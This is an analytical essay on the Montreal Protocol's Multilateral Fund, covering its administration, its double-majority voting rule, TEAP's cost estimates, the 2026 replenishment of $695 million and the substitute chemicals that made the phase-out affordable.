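On average, the World Bank took 26 months to get from an agreement to its first payment, while UNDP took 12 and UNIDO nine and a half. The Bank argued that working through local institutions built skills and gave governments a stake in the outcome. Kelly found this plausible, but her review did not measure how much extra capacity countries had gained from the Bank's slower approach. The Committee later modelled its 2001 strategy on that approach.

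Projects continued to run late, but they were late much more often than they failed. ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) found that the average project was planned for 20 months and took 31. It also found that the average project ended slightly more chemical use than planned, at a slightly lower cost per kilogram.

The agencies' fees drew criticism too. UNDP, UNEP and UNIDO originally received 13 per cent on top of each project's cost, and the World Bank later moved to the same rate, keeping 10 per cent and passing 3 per cent to its local partners. In 1997 the Fund was aiming to lower fees to about 10 per cent. The Committee eventually gave each agency a core budget of $1.5 million a year plus 7.5 per cent of the cost of its projects. An agency with $50 million of projects in a year would receive $5.25 million, or 10.5 per cent, instead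 of $6.5 million.

Early planning was weak as well. According to Kelly, COWIconsult's *Study on the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (1995) found that some governments had little interest in their own country programmes, which stalled projects. Many programmes also had unrealistic timetables, because in the early 1990s nobody could confidently estimate what the alternatives would cost. The agencies competed for projects instead of dividing the work, so they looked for big factories that were ready to start. The UN climate science panel's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* also cites COWIconsult for the finding that the early methods favoured larger enterprises.

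By 2004 the process had improved. ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004) found that the Secretariat had largely stopped agencies from duplicating one another's projects, and that the Committee had planned well enough for countries to meet their deadlines. Its criticisms were mostly about management. The Committee's guidance consisted largely of precedents that new members struggled to learn. The agencies' accounts did not always match the treasurer's, and agencies learned little from their annual scores about how to avoid further delays. In 2012, ICF International still thought the reporting rules could be simpler.

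The evaluations have weaknesses. Parties told Kelly that its ties to the implementing agencies had made it hard for COWIconsult to write a tough report, and COWIconsult's study did not examine the Secretariat. Kelly worked for the evaluation department of the World Bank, which was the Fund's largest agency, though the department reports independently to the Bank's board. ICF carried out the 2004 and 2012 reviews under steering panels of the treaty's parties, and its 2004 grades were its own judgments. The parties then called the Fund "an efficient and effective instrument" in *Decision XXIV/11*. The figures for delays and payments are more reliable than this praise because the reviewers took them from project records.

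### Whether the Fund needed its own secretariat

While governments were still negotiating the Fund, Schmidt's *Study on the role that new or existing institutions might play* set out the issues they should consider before choosing a financial mechanism. They created a small new secretariat to review requests and used large existing agencies to carry out the work, rather than giving the whole job to an existing body.

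The best argument for a separate secretariat is that nobody involved in a proposal before it reaches the Secretariat benefits from a smaller grant. An agency that earns 13 per cent on each project gains from a bigger grant, as does the factory that receives it, and the government has little reason to object. The Secretariat earns nothing from an approval and runs no projects, so it can remove a cost without losing income. COWIconsult credited the review by the Committee and Secretariat with keeping ineligible costs out, which left money for more projects.

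The Secretariat and the Executive Committee's meetings were also cheap. By March 2004 the Fund had set aside $42.2 million to cover them from 1991 to 2005, about 2.5 per cent of everything it had allocated. The agencies' fees came to several times as much.

However, the Secretariat repeated some work the agencies had already done. The World Bank sent each of its projects to an outside specialist before submitting it, though Greenpeace complained that some members of the Bank's expert group had close links to companies making the substitute chemicals. A second review takes time, but it does not seem to have caused most of the delay. ICF International found the approval procedures generally efficient, and the long waits that GAO described came after approval.

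A more serious problem is that the reviewers also judged their own system. The Fund had no senior evaluation officer until 1999. The officer then worked inside the Secretariat, and the Committee could not agree on how independent the post should be from the Secretariat's chief. In 2025 the Committee adopted a policy that leaves routine monitoring to the Secretariat and gives a dedicated officer a more independent evaluation role.

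Donors sometimes do without this kind of review. American officials chose and supervised the projects that dismantled Soviet weapons, and the programme worked. But it had one donor and a handful of recipients. The Fund had dozens of donors and more than a hundred recipients, and a donor that doubted a request from a distant country needed somebody to check it. A separate reviewer is most useful when donors do not spend the money themselves.

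### Whether good administration made donors pay

This system may have made the Fund's money go further without making donors more willing to provide it. The early 1990s are the best test, because donors had to decide whether to pay before they had seen the system work.

Donors promised the first $240 million before the Secretariat existed. They raised the budget to $455 million for 1994–1996, although the Fund had not yet had an outside evaluation and had no cost ceilings by industry or programme-wide monitoring. By the end of 1996 the agencies had disbursed less than half of the money for approved projects, but donors still agreed to $466 million for the next three years. A donor waiting for proof of good administration would have had good reason to hold back.

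By January 1997 donors had paid about $550 million of the $688 million they owed for 1991–1996, or 80 per cent. Of the 49 countries that owed money, 22 had paid in full and 13, including the United States, had paid most of it. Another 11 had paid nothing. These were mainly former Soviet states in economic collapse, whose failure to pay had little to do with the quality of the Secretariat.

The payment record improved later. ICF Consulting put payments at over 92 per cent of the agreed contributions for 1991–2003, though 20 of the 51 donors still owed something. This figure is firmer than the minimum of 76 per cent implied by the Fund's spending, but the figures cover different debts. In 1997 the parties had removed countries that had not ratified the 1990 amendments from the list of contributors, and ICF left out disputed contributions. Both changes would raise the percentage even if every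 donor behaved as before, so the higher figure does not prove that better administration persuaded donors to pay.

UNEP's *Report of the Twelfth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1995) records a spokesman for the industrialised countries calling the Fund one of the UN's most successful, with 86 per cent of projected contributions paid. At the same meeting, UNEP's head complained that contributions were "very much in arrears" and that good projects could not go ahead. Both could be right, because the Committee could not approve new projects without new contributions, even while the agencies still held large sums for projects it had approved earlier.

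On the other hand, although the Fund was untested in 1991, the World Bank and the UN agencies were not. Donors also held half the seats on the Committee, so they could expect to stop waste before it happened. They may also have treated each improvement as a condition for the next round of money. The parties took up COWIconsult's findings in 1995, a year before they negotiated the next budget, and the Committee then worked through a list of 21 reforms. But by 1998 it had fully or partly completed only 11, and donors had already agreed the new budget.

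American lawmakers did care how the Fund was run. The House subcommittee asked GAO to examine how the Fund controlled its money, and GAO described several safeguards and reported no scandal. A bad report might have made the next appropriation harder to secure. But the United States had paid the last of its 1991–1996 dues in May 1997, two months before GAO testified, so the findings cannot explain that payment.

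GAO's *International Environmental Agreements* (2002) found that the United States had fallen 25 per cent short of its pledge under the climate convention, but only 6 per cent short under the Montreal Protocol. Much of the climate money went through the Global Environment Facility, which, like the Multilateral Fund, had a secretariat and used the World Bank, UNDP and UNEP to run projects. Congress met the two pledges to different degrees even though the two funds were administered in similar ways.

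The order of events suggests that donors who already meant to pay built the administration, then improved it because they were paying. Cost ceilings, monitoring, an evaluation officer and payment against verified results all came after donors had started paying. These controls may have prevented a scandal that would have given a reluctant legislature an excuse to stop paying, but nobody can test that because no such scandal occurred.

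Some administrative details directly affected payment in small ways. From 1993 donors could pay with promissory notes, which the Fund usually cashed in six instalments over three years. ICF Consulting found that this flexibility made payments slightly more punctual. A fixed exchange rate helped donors to budget in their own currencies. ICF also found that a few donors had failed to pay because the treasurer had never sent them a request.

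## Equal seats and the double-majority vote

The reviewers who cut a government's request worked for an Executive Committee in which recipient governments held half the seats. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 academic article, calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". By contrast, countries that put more capital into the World Bank have more votes there.

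The voting rule could explain the Fund's record if it made recipients trust the decisions and donors willing to pay. But according to Birmpili, the Committee had never used the rule by 2023, so any effect must come from how members expect a vote would go.

### The rule and its arithmetic

Article 10, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, requires the parties to decide matters about the Fund by consensus "whenever possible". If every effort at consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 countries voting and a majority of the donors voting. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* applies the same rule to the Committee's fourteen members.

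If all fourteen members vote, a decision needs ten votes to reach two thirds, including at least four from each side.

| Yes votes from one group | Yes votes from the other | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails: one group lacks a majority |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails: short of two thirds |

Four members of either group can therefore block a decision, and so can any five members drawn from both. Neither group can pass a decision alone, because each has seven votes and a decision needs ten.

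Equal seats and the two-thirds threshold already stop either group from acting alone. Also requiring a majority in each group changes the result in only one case, when all seven members of one group and exactly three of the other vote yes.

The double majority matters far more when all the parties meet to set the Fund's budget. More than 140 of the treaty's 198 parties are Article 5 countries. Under a plain two-thirds rule, 132 votes would pass a budget, so these developing countries could pass one on their own and the donors would have to pay for it. The double majority lets half of the donors, about 25 countries, block it.

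Abstentions lower the number of votes needed to pass a decision. Under UNEP's *Annex VI*, the Committee follows the procedure for meetings of all the parties on anything its own rules don't cover, and UNEP's *Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts members who abstain as not voting. If two members of each group abstained, ten would vote and seven could pass a decision, provided that at least three came from each group.

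The groups share power in other ways. The chair alternates between them every year, and the vice-chair always comes from the other group. The Committee nominates the head of the Fund Secretariat, so recipients have a say in choosing the official whose staff reduce their grants. Article 10 requires the recipient country's agreement before the Fund spends money there.

### The bargain of 1990

Most donors wanted the World Bank to manage the money, which would have left control with the countries that supplied it. Developing countries wanted a new fund governed by the treaty's parties, with one vote for each country. According to a UNEP paper for the 1990 talks, most government representatives in the working group were leaning towards a separate trust fund.

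In June 1990 UNEP circulated a draft under which the parties would try to agree the budget by consensus and, as a last resort, adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Under that rule, donors would have risked losing control of their contributions as more developing countries joined. The London meeting kept one vote for each country but also required a majority among donors and a majority among developing countries, which gave each group a veto.

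The same meeting changed the rule for tightening the treaty's deadlines. Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority needed to tighten them also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrialised countries used most of those chemicals, so this condition protected them but gave developing countries almost no protection. The London Amendment, as published by UNEP, instead required a majority in each of the two groups.

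Developing countries had good reason to want this second veto. Tighter deadlines of this kind take effect without each country ratifying them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The new rule let developing countries refuse faster cuts if donors did not offer enough money to pay for them.

As the largest contributor, the United States also wanted a guaranteed seat on the Committee. The Committee's first terms of reference, UNEP's *Annex IV*, reserve no seat for any country and leave each group to choose its own members. Donors could still choose the United States every time. The Multilateral Fund lists it as a member for 2025, and the parties elected it again for 2026.

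The United States gained more from its seat than from the vote that came with it. The double-majority rule counts donors equally however much they pay. In 2025, for example, Belgium, Italy, Lithuania and Sweden could have joined six developing countries to approve a project over the objections of the United States, Japan and Canada. The rule protects donors as a group, but the United States, as the largest donor, depends on the members' habit of deciding by consensus instead, which lets any member block a project by objecting.

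### What an unused vote can do

Negotiators seeking consensus are unlikely to accept much less than a vote would give them. Under the ozone rule, neither group can outvote the other. Recipients can tolerate strict limits on their grants because donors cannot tighten those limits without their agreement. Donors can pay into a fund they do not control because it cannot adopt a new kind of spending if most of them object.

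A single country, by contrast, can delay a decision by holding out, but it knows that the others could call a vote and win. This gives it a reason to settle, which may be why a consensus rule backed by a vote produces fewer deadlocks than consensus alone.

The Committee set cost ceilings and made large cuts to funding requests, yet none of its developing-country members pressed an objection to these decisions as far as a vote. This is the best evidence that recipients accepted results they disliked.

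Recipients may instead have accepted the limits because a smaller grant was better than none, and they might have done the same in a fund run entirely by donors. China's conditions for signing do not settle whether shared control mattered, because Zhao and Ortolano describe them as concerning the help itself rather than who would control it.

The veto also helps recipients less in votes on the size of the budget. Donors that block a project keep their money, but developing countries that block a budget because it is too small may get no new money at all. They have some leverage, since the treaty excuses countries that miss their targets for lack of funds, but using it would put the phase-out at risk.

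In the latest replenishment, the recipients' veto did not get them a budget close to TEAP's first estimate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that this estimate was between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the needs TEAP had identified. Australia and the United States answered that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The Ozone Secretariat's summary of the Kigali meeting in November gives the agreed total as $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure. TEAP's first estimate may well have been too high, and delegates had asked it for a supplementary report.

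### The dispute over an Implementation Committee seat

The parties' habit of deciding by consensus came under unusual strain in 2025, in a dispute over the Implementation Committee. This is a separate body of ten countries that examines possible breaches of the treaty and recommends responses. Each of five regional groups normally nominates its own candidates, and the parties approve the whole list without a vote.

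At the November 2025 meeting in Nairobi, the Eastern European group could not agree on a candidate. Its members were already arguing over whether five Central Asian countries belonged in it. Kazakhstan, one of the five, nominated itself for a donor seat on the Fund's Executive Committee, and nobody objected. Czechia then nominated itself for the vacant seat on the Implementation Committee. Russia objected that the parties should elect only candidates whom the regional groups had formally put forward.

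The co-chair suspended the meeting for ninety minutes. When it resumed, twenty-four countries, including the United States, Germany and France, spoke in support of Czechia, while Kyrgyzstan supported Russia. The co-chairs then proposed several compromises, which Russia rejected. Shortly after midnight the parties agreed to leave the seat empty and hold an extraordinary meeting the following July.

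They could have held an election instead. UNEP's *Rules applicable to the election of the officers* explains that a contested seat goes to a secret ballot, in which a simple majority of the parties voting is enough. At least 132 parties must be present. The parties had never used this procedure to fill a seat on the Implementation Committee.

By July 2026 the region had two candidates. Meg Seki warned delegates in Bangkok that they might have to vote, which would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's forty years, according to UNEP's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The extraordinary meeting began almost an hour late while the regional group kept talking. The group settled on Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan, the other candidate, gave way "in the interest of consensus", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. The parties approved the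 full list by acclamation before noon.

The parties spent eight months and an extra meeting avoiding a ballot over one seat on a body that makes recommendations, without resolving the underlying quarrel. Kazakhstan and its neighbours still wanted the parties to recognise their place in the Eastern European group, the European Union maintained that the group had to decide for itself, and the parties deferred the question to their November meeting.

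This episode is weaker evidence about the double majority than about consensus. The election would have needed only a simple majority, so neither donors nor developing countries had a veto as a group, and no money was at stake. The parties still avoided a vote, which suggests that their habit of consensus does not depend on the Fund's voting rule. But they reached agreement only when a ballot was imminent. The prospect of losing may have persuaded Uzbekistan to withdraw, and a voting rule is meant to encourage such concessions even when no vote is held.

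### Other funds with balanced boards

If shared control made donors pay, donors should also have good payment records at other funds that balance donors and recipients. The two closest comparisons are the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances projects under the climate and biodiversity treaties, and the Green Climate Fund.

| Fund | Seats | Vote if consensus fails | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
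| Multilateral Fund | 7 donor, 7 Article 5 | Two thirds, with a majority of each group | Four members of one group, or any five |
| Global Environment Facility | 14 developed, 16 developing, 2 from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 60 per cent of member countries and 60 per cent of contributions | Countries with more than 40 per cent of either |
| Green Climate Fund | 12 developed, 12 developing | Four fifths; no voting procedure before 2019 | Four members of one group, or any five |

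The GEF's voting system is a compromise between the World Bank's and the ozone treaty's. Its second majority is weighted by contributions, so a few large donors can block a decision, which gives them more formal power than they have in the Multilateral Fund. Donors are also reassured that a familiar institution, the World Bank, is the trustee of the GEF's money under the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*. Yet GAO's figures for climate funding suggest that the United States paid the GEF less reliably than the Multilateral Fund, which is evidence against the idea that formal power makes donors pay.

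The Green Climate Fund comes closer to the ozone model, with equal seats and a veto for each group. Before 2019 its board had no way to vote, so a single American objection could hold up a decision. Yet the United States paid only a third of what it had pledged. It paid reliably to dismantle Soviet weapons, although the recipients had no vote. Shared control therefore fails the second condition for an explanation, because of these two promises the United States kept only the one made without it.

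The GEF's council and the Green Climate Fund's board have less influence over payment than their voting rules suggest. They decide how to spend money, but contributors decide how much to give in separate pledging rounds. Under Article 10, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decide both the Multilateral Fund's total budget and each donor's percentage of it. Recipients take part in that decision, which sets a specific sum for each donor to pay.

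This difference may have helped because an American official asking Congress for money could point to an amount that the United States had accepted under a treaty, while a pledge to the Green Climate Fund was the choice of one administration. But no majority of the parties can make a legislature or a finance ministry pay. Some donors paid nothing towards the first two budgets for years, although the parties had adopted both by consensus.

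## The size of the bill and how it was calculated

Before the parties agree a budget for the Fund, TEAP estimates what Article 5 countries will need to meet their deadlines over the next three years. The parties negotiate the total, and a formula divides the new money among the donors. The sums have been small by the standards of international aid, and among the promises compared earlier, size fits the outcomes better than any other factor. But donors may also find a bill easier to pay when someone has worked out what it is for and when it will end. In 2026 the parties agreed a budget far below TEAP's estimates, which gives a way to see how much the calculation matters.

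### From deadlines to a total

For 2027–2029, TEAP set up a task force of eighteen experts, twelve of them from Article 5 countries. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*, the parties required a "compliance-based" method, so the task force had to estimate the cost of the cuts that the treaty requires. It had to consider past project costs and the Executive Committee's price ceilings. It could consult the Fund's business plan but had to reach its own figure.

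For each country, TEAP started with the cut the country must make, subtracted whatever the Fund had already agreed to pay for, and multiplied the rest by a cost per kilogram for each industry. It then took 15 per cent off the factory costs to allow for foreign ownership, and added the agencies' fees and the cost of preparing and checking plans. The table gives its first estimate, from May 2026.

| Need in 2027–2029 ($ million) | Low estimate | High estimate |
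|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFC use | 451 | 573 |
| Reducing HFCs | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| Ozone offices, agencies' core costs, Secretariat and Committee | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

The lowest and highest totals are $473 million apart. About $122 million of the gap depends on whether ending HCFC use costs what similar projects have cost in the past or as much as the Committee's ceilings allow. Another $83 million depends on whether TEAP counts the higher cost per kilogram of converting small firms.

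The remaining $268 million of the range comes from timing. Many countries already have a first HFC plan and will need a second to reach the 30 per cent cut due in 2035. On TEAP's faster schedule, the Fund would pay 60 per cent of the cost of those second plans in 2027–2029, and on the slower one it would pay nothing for them until 2030. Both schedules come to the same $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion for cutting HFC use over the nine years to 2035, so more than half of the range came from when donors would pay, with little effect on the total.

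TEAP's choice to calculate reductions from each country's baseline caused more argument. For most Article 5 countries, the HFC baseline is average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of the country's HCFC baseline. Suppose a country used 100 units of HFCs a year in that period and has an HCFC baseline of 100 units. Its HFC baseline is 165 units, and the 10 per cent cut due in 2029 lowers its limit to 148.5. If the country now uses 120 units, it can comply without cutting anything, but TEAP's method would still include the cost of cutting 16.5 units. TEAP told the United States that it had calculated reductions this way, as its instructions required.

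One reason to use this method is that demand for refrigeration and air conditioning is growing, so a country that uses 120 units today could pass 148.5 by 2029 if nobody helped its factories and technicians to change. Another is that counting only actual use would give less money to countries that had held their consumption down. Still, the method includes the cost of changes that some countries will not have to make.

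Some other assumptions raised the total and others lowered it. TEAP assumed that the 19 Article 5 countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would all ratify it by 2029, which it conceded to Japan was optimistic. It left out the cost of the national teams that manage projects, and warned that including them and dropping the deduction for foreign ownership could raise the total by about 15 per cent.

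### What each donor owes

Each donor's share of the new money is based on the United Nations scale of assessments, which covers all UN members. Because Article 5 countries pay nothing into the Fund, the donors' shares are raised to total 100 per cent, but no donor may owe more than 22 per cent.

Suppose the donors together pay 70 per cent of the UN budget, including 22 per cent from the United States. Without the cap, the United States would owe 22/70 of the Fund's contributions, or 31 per cent. With the cap, it owes 22 per cent, and the others divide the remaining 78 per cent in proportion to their UN shares. A country that pays 3.5 per cent of the UN budget would owe about 5.7 per cent of the Fund's contributions. The cap shifts part of the American share to Japan, Germany and the other donors.

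The Fund's budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, or about $322 million a year, but donors owed only $175 million a year in new contributions. The American share of 22 per cent was therefore about $38.5 million a year, rather than the $71 million it would have been if new contributions had covered the whole budget. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the more than $60 billion the United States gave in official aid in 2023. If the aid budget had since halved, the share would still be about an eighth of one per cent.

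The climate goal of mobilising $100 billion a year is more than five hundred times the Fund's annual new contributions. The comparison is rough, because much of the climate money is not grants, but no adjustment for that would close the gap.

### A bill with an end

The Fund's payments shrink as each chemical goes out of use, which may ease a donor's worry about paying even a small yearly sum for ever. TEAP's estimate for HCFCs falls from at least $451 million in 2027–2029 to less than $100 million in 2030–2032, and TEAP expects no new HCFC commitments after that. For the Fund as a whole, allAfrica (2026) reports estimates of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600 million to $700 million for 2033–2035.

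The Fund's rules help make these endings final. Each country agrees on a starting point for its consumption, and the Fund subtracts each reduction it agrees to pay for. Once a country accepts a plan to end all its HCFC use, it has no further reductions to claim for. If it later decides to keep a small amount for servicing old equipment, the Committee can change its targets but does not add money. Without such a rule, a government could be paid twice for the same reduction.

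The climate promise has no comparable rule. A donor that pays its share one year owes as much the next, and governments have since tripled the goal. There is no list of tasks for governments to complete.

The Fund's end date has moved, however. The CFC phase-out was due to finish in 2010, but the parties also added HCFCs and then HFCs, and the last Article 5 deadline for HFCs is now 2047. Donors may have tolerated these extensions because they had agreed to each one and the yearly cost hardly rose. New contributions stayed between $400 million and $526 million in every three-year period from 1994 to 2026, even as the list of chemicals grew and inflation reduced what the money could buy.

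A finite, costed bill also cannot explain why donors paid at the start, because nobody could estimate the total with confidence until the Fund had paid for enough factories to establish the cost per kilogram. The bill is more likely to have helped donors continue than to have persuaded them to begin. Even that is mostly inference, since there is little direct evidence that finance ministries cited the end date as their reason for paying.

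### Small bills that did not settle the matter

The IAEA's technical cooperation fund costs its members a little over half of what the Multilateral Fund's donors owed each year in 2024–2026. Members pay nearly all of their target, so a small bill probably makes payment easier. But these payments have not ended the dispute over Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because nobody has put a price on the exchange of nuclear technology that the treaty promises.

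The bill for a frontier AI agreement would be hard to calculate, because a supplier that refuses an export licence cannot make up for it by paying more. The Montreal Protocol made a narrower promise, to pay for a change that engineers could describe and price, so donors and recipients could argue about the amount while agreeing on what the money was for.

Size is a weaker explanation for the shortfall at the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with the effects of climate change. Its target is at least $300 million a year, close to the Multilateral Fund's average yearly budget in 2024–2026. At the COP31 summit in November 2026, governments pledged $50.2 million, about a sixth of that, according to UA.News' *Climate fund raised only $50.2 million at UN conference*. Spain promised $27.8 million, more than half of the total. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy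 and Australia announced no pledges.

Some of these governments may pledge later, and one summit doesn't show how they will pay over time. Even so, several of the richest donors pledged nothing toward a target they could easily have afforded. The target expressed an ambition and was not calculated from legal obligations. The Adaptation Fund also had no scale that assigned Britain or France a share, so both could leave the target to other donors without falling into arrears.

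### The 2026 negotiation

In the latest replenishment, donors contested the calculation itself. The argument began in Nairobi in November 2025, when the parties were writing TEAP's instructions. The United States said repeatedly that the 2024–2026 budget had been too high and that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that follows the treaty. The parties compromised by asking TEAP to estimate the cost of everything they had already decided, using a method tied to compliance, and to examine separately what it would cost if some countries cut HFCs faster than the treaty requires.

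TEAP presented its first estimate in Bangkok in July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) reports that Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for "credible and realistic" figures. They wanted TEAP to start from countries' actual consumption, use past costs, and check how much of earlier budgets the Fund had spent. The United States accused the panel of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". New Zealand complained that overestimates had produced a large carry-over.

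Recipient countries objected that the estimate left out some costs. Cuba argued that countries with little consumption need more money per kilogram, because a customs system or a training course costs much the same however small the market. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted TEAP to include every aspect of compliance, including digital tools and the recovery of used refrigerants. China, the largest consumer, opposed any special method for individual countries because such a method could have reduced its own estimate.

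A smaller group, with co-chairs from the Maldives and the Netherlands, spent the week turning these complaints into a second set of instructions. Several countries resisted basing the estimate on the latest consumption. The group agreed to ask TEAP to test other assumptions about baselines and timing, and to use costs and average funding levels from the previous six years.

TEAP's second estimate of the funding needed was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, about 4 per cent lower at each end than its first. The group had also asked for a high estimate of the cost of managing used refrigerants, so some added costs may have offset savings elsewhere.

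When the parties met in Kigali on 2 November, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked them for an "adequate and predictable" replenishment. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency recommended only a budget similar to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The $965 million was more than a fifth below TEAP's lower figure.

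The talks overran by a night, ending early on Saturday, 7 November. The parties agreed on $695 million, 57 per cent of TEAP's lower figure. The Ozone Secretariat described the package as "continued and adequate support". Its summary does not attribute positions to individual governments, so the previous July's arguments are the best guide to what donors wanted.

### What the cut means

The table separates new money from carry-over and interest, and assumes that the United States pays 22 per cent.

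| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget ($ million) | 965 | 695 | –28% |
| Carry-over and interest ($ million) | 439.4 | 335 | –24% |
| New contributions ($ million) | 525.6 | 360 | –32% |
| New contributions per year ($ million) | 175.2 | 120 | –32% |
| American share per year ($ million) | 38.5 | 26.4 | –32% |

In 2023 IISD reported the "largest-ever replenishment", just short of $1 billion, without mentioning that nearly half of it was carry-over or interest. The new money was also a record, but only 5 per cent above the $500 million of 2018–2020. The 2026 total of $695 million is the second largest in the Fund's history, but the $360 million of new money in it is the smallest amount since the interim fund of 1991–1993.

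The Fund may need less new money because it is spending slowly. If the $335 million is what will remain of the $965 million, the Fund will have used or committed about $630 million, or 65 per cent. In that case, the American forecast in Nairobi was slightly too pessimistic. The new budget of $695 million would be about a tenth more than the Fund used or committed in the previous period, and with $335 million in hand, donors needed to add exactly $360 million.

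According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Committee had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million. TEAP expected HFC work in 2027–2029 alone to need at least four times that amount. HFC use in Article 5 countries has been falling since 2023, although most of them do not have to cut it yet. TEAP found that HFC production in China and India was so far below the treaty's limits that neither country would need money to close plants before 2030.

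The other reading is that donors have become less willing to pay. In 2023 they added $525.6 million even though the carry-over was about $94 million larger than in 2026. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* notes that the United States has since withdrawn from international climate funds, including from commitments it had already made. Before the Kigali deal, allAfrica reported that pressure on national budgets could make a large package difficult.

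The cut saves the United States about $12 million a year, so budget pressure, at least in the narrow sense, is a poor explanation for the American position. The United States is probably arguing so hard because it either believes that the Fund has too much money or dislikes this kind of spending on principle.

The underspending is not independent evidence either, because donors hold half the seats on the Committee that approves projects. If the Committee is strict, money goes unspent, and its members can then cite the balance as proof that the budget was too large. Slow preparation by agencies and recipients, a problem since the 1990s, would also leave money unspent. The figures therefore don't show whether there were too few good projects or the Committee was reluctant to approve them.

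The 2029 and 2030 deadlines are a reason to doubt that past spending is a good guide to the next three years. TEAP first estimated that HCFCs and standing costs alone would take $580 million to $702 million. If those figures are right, the $695 million leaves at most $115 million for HFCs, which require at least $702 million. If TEAP has also overstated the HCFC costs, the shortfall will be smaller.

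On balance, slower spending explains the size of the cut better than a general retreat by donors does. The new money matches what the Fund would need to continue at its recent pace, and the parties, including the recipients, agreed to the package. But donors treated TEAP's calculation as a starting point for negotiation and recent spending as the real measure of need, so recipients bear most of the risk that costs will rise. TEAP's calculation still gave recipients a public figure to judge the result against, which climate negotiators lack.

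The Committee's spending before 2030 should help settle the question. If it runs out of money while sound HFC plans are waiting, donors will have cut too far. If it again leaves a third of the budget unused, their doubts about TEAP's method will look justified. The parties can spend the $335 million carry-over only once, and without another, donors would have to nearly double their new contributions to keep the budget at $695 million in 2030–2032.

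## Substitute chemicals and the cost of switching

TEAP can estimate the cost of a cut in HCFC or HFC use because engineers already know which chemicals and machines will replace the old ones. Governments knew much less about the alternatives in 1987, when they agreed to halve CFC use. In a later draft on how to calculate developing countries' costs, UNEP warned of "significant uncertainties" about the options likely to be available. Affordable substitutes may help explain the Fund's record, depending on when they became available and what difference they made to the people paying.

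### What replaced each chemical

No single chemical could replace CFCs, because refrigerators, foam and spray cans used them for different purposes. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) traces how manufacturers moved from CFCs to their replacements. Jha and Hoffmann's *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* collects studies of how firms in India, South Korea and Thailand switched. The table combines findings from both works with DeSombre's.

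| Use | Old chemical | Main replacements | Available | Price compared with the old chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | CFCs | Hydrocarbons such as liquefied petroleum gas | 1970s | Lower |
| Foam | CFC-11 | HCFC-141b, cyclopentane | After 1987 | HCFC-141b lower in India by the late 1990s |
| Cleaning electronics | CFC-113, methyl chloroform | Other solvents and cleaning methods | From 1988 | Little extra cost in Thailand |
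| Refrigerators, car air conditioners | CFC-12 | HFC-134a, hydrocarbons | 1990 | HFC-134a about double by 2015, after inflation |
| Fixed fire-fighting systems | Halon 1301 | HFC-227ea | Mid-1990s | Two to three times higher |

Spray cans were the easiest case. DeSombre notes that DuPont had introduced other propellants in the 1970s under pressure from consumers. In India a state-owned company held the technology for hydrocarbon propellants, and makers of insecticide sprays seem to have begun switching before the Montreal Protocol existed. Asthma inhalers took longer, because patients breathe the propellant in and regulators have to approve each new product. Manufacturers had no alternative for inhalers until 1995.

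Foam makers used CFC-11 to create the bubbles in foam. In 1987 chemical companies were still testing a substitute, HCFC-141b, and had not begun making it commercially. A decade later it cost Indian firms less than CFCs, and no patent prevented them from producing it. Makers of flexible foam, the kind in cushions, had another cheap alternative that only required good ventilation.

Electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and methyl chloroform. In 1988 DuPont and the American telephone company AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging.

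Switching was harder in refrigeration. In 1987 the substitute HFC-134a existed only in laboratory quantities, and nobody had begun the long-term toxicity tests. A panel convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1988 expected new compounds to take five to ten years to reach the market, but DuPont and the British company ICI opened the first commercial HFC-134a plants in 1990. World output reached 50,000 tonnes within four years and doubled in the next three.

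The price of HFC-134a also turned out lower than companies had forecast. CFCs cost about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1980s. DuPont expected HFC-134a to cost three to five times as much, and ICI six to eight times. Indian producers reported a world price of no more than $3 in 1997. By 2015 it was about $7, slightly more than double the 1980s CFC price after adjusting for inflation. DeSombre gives a higher figure, five to ten times the price of CFCs, but she was writing in 2000 about substitutes in general.

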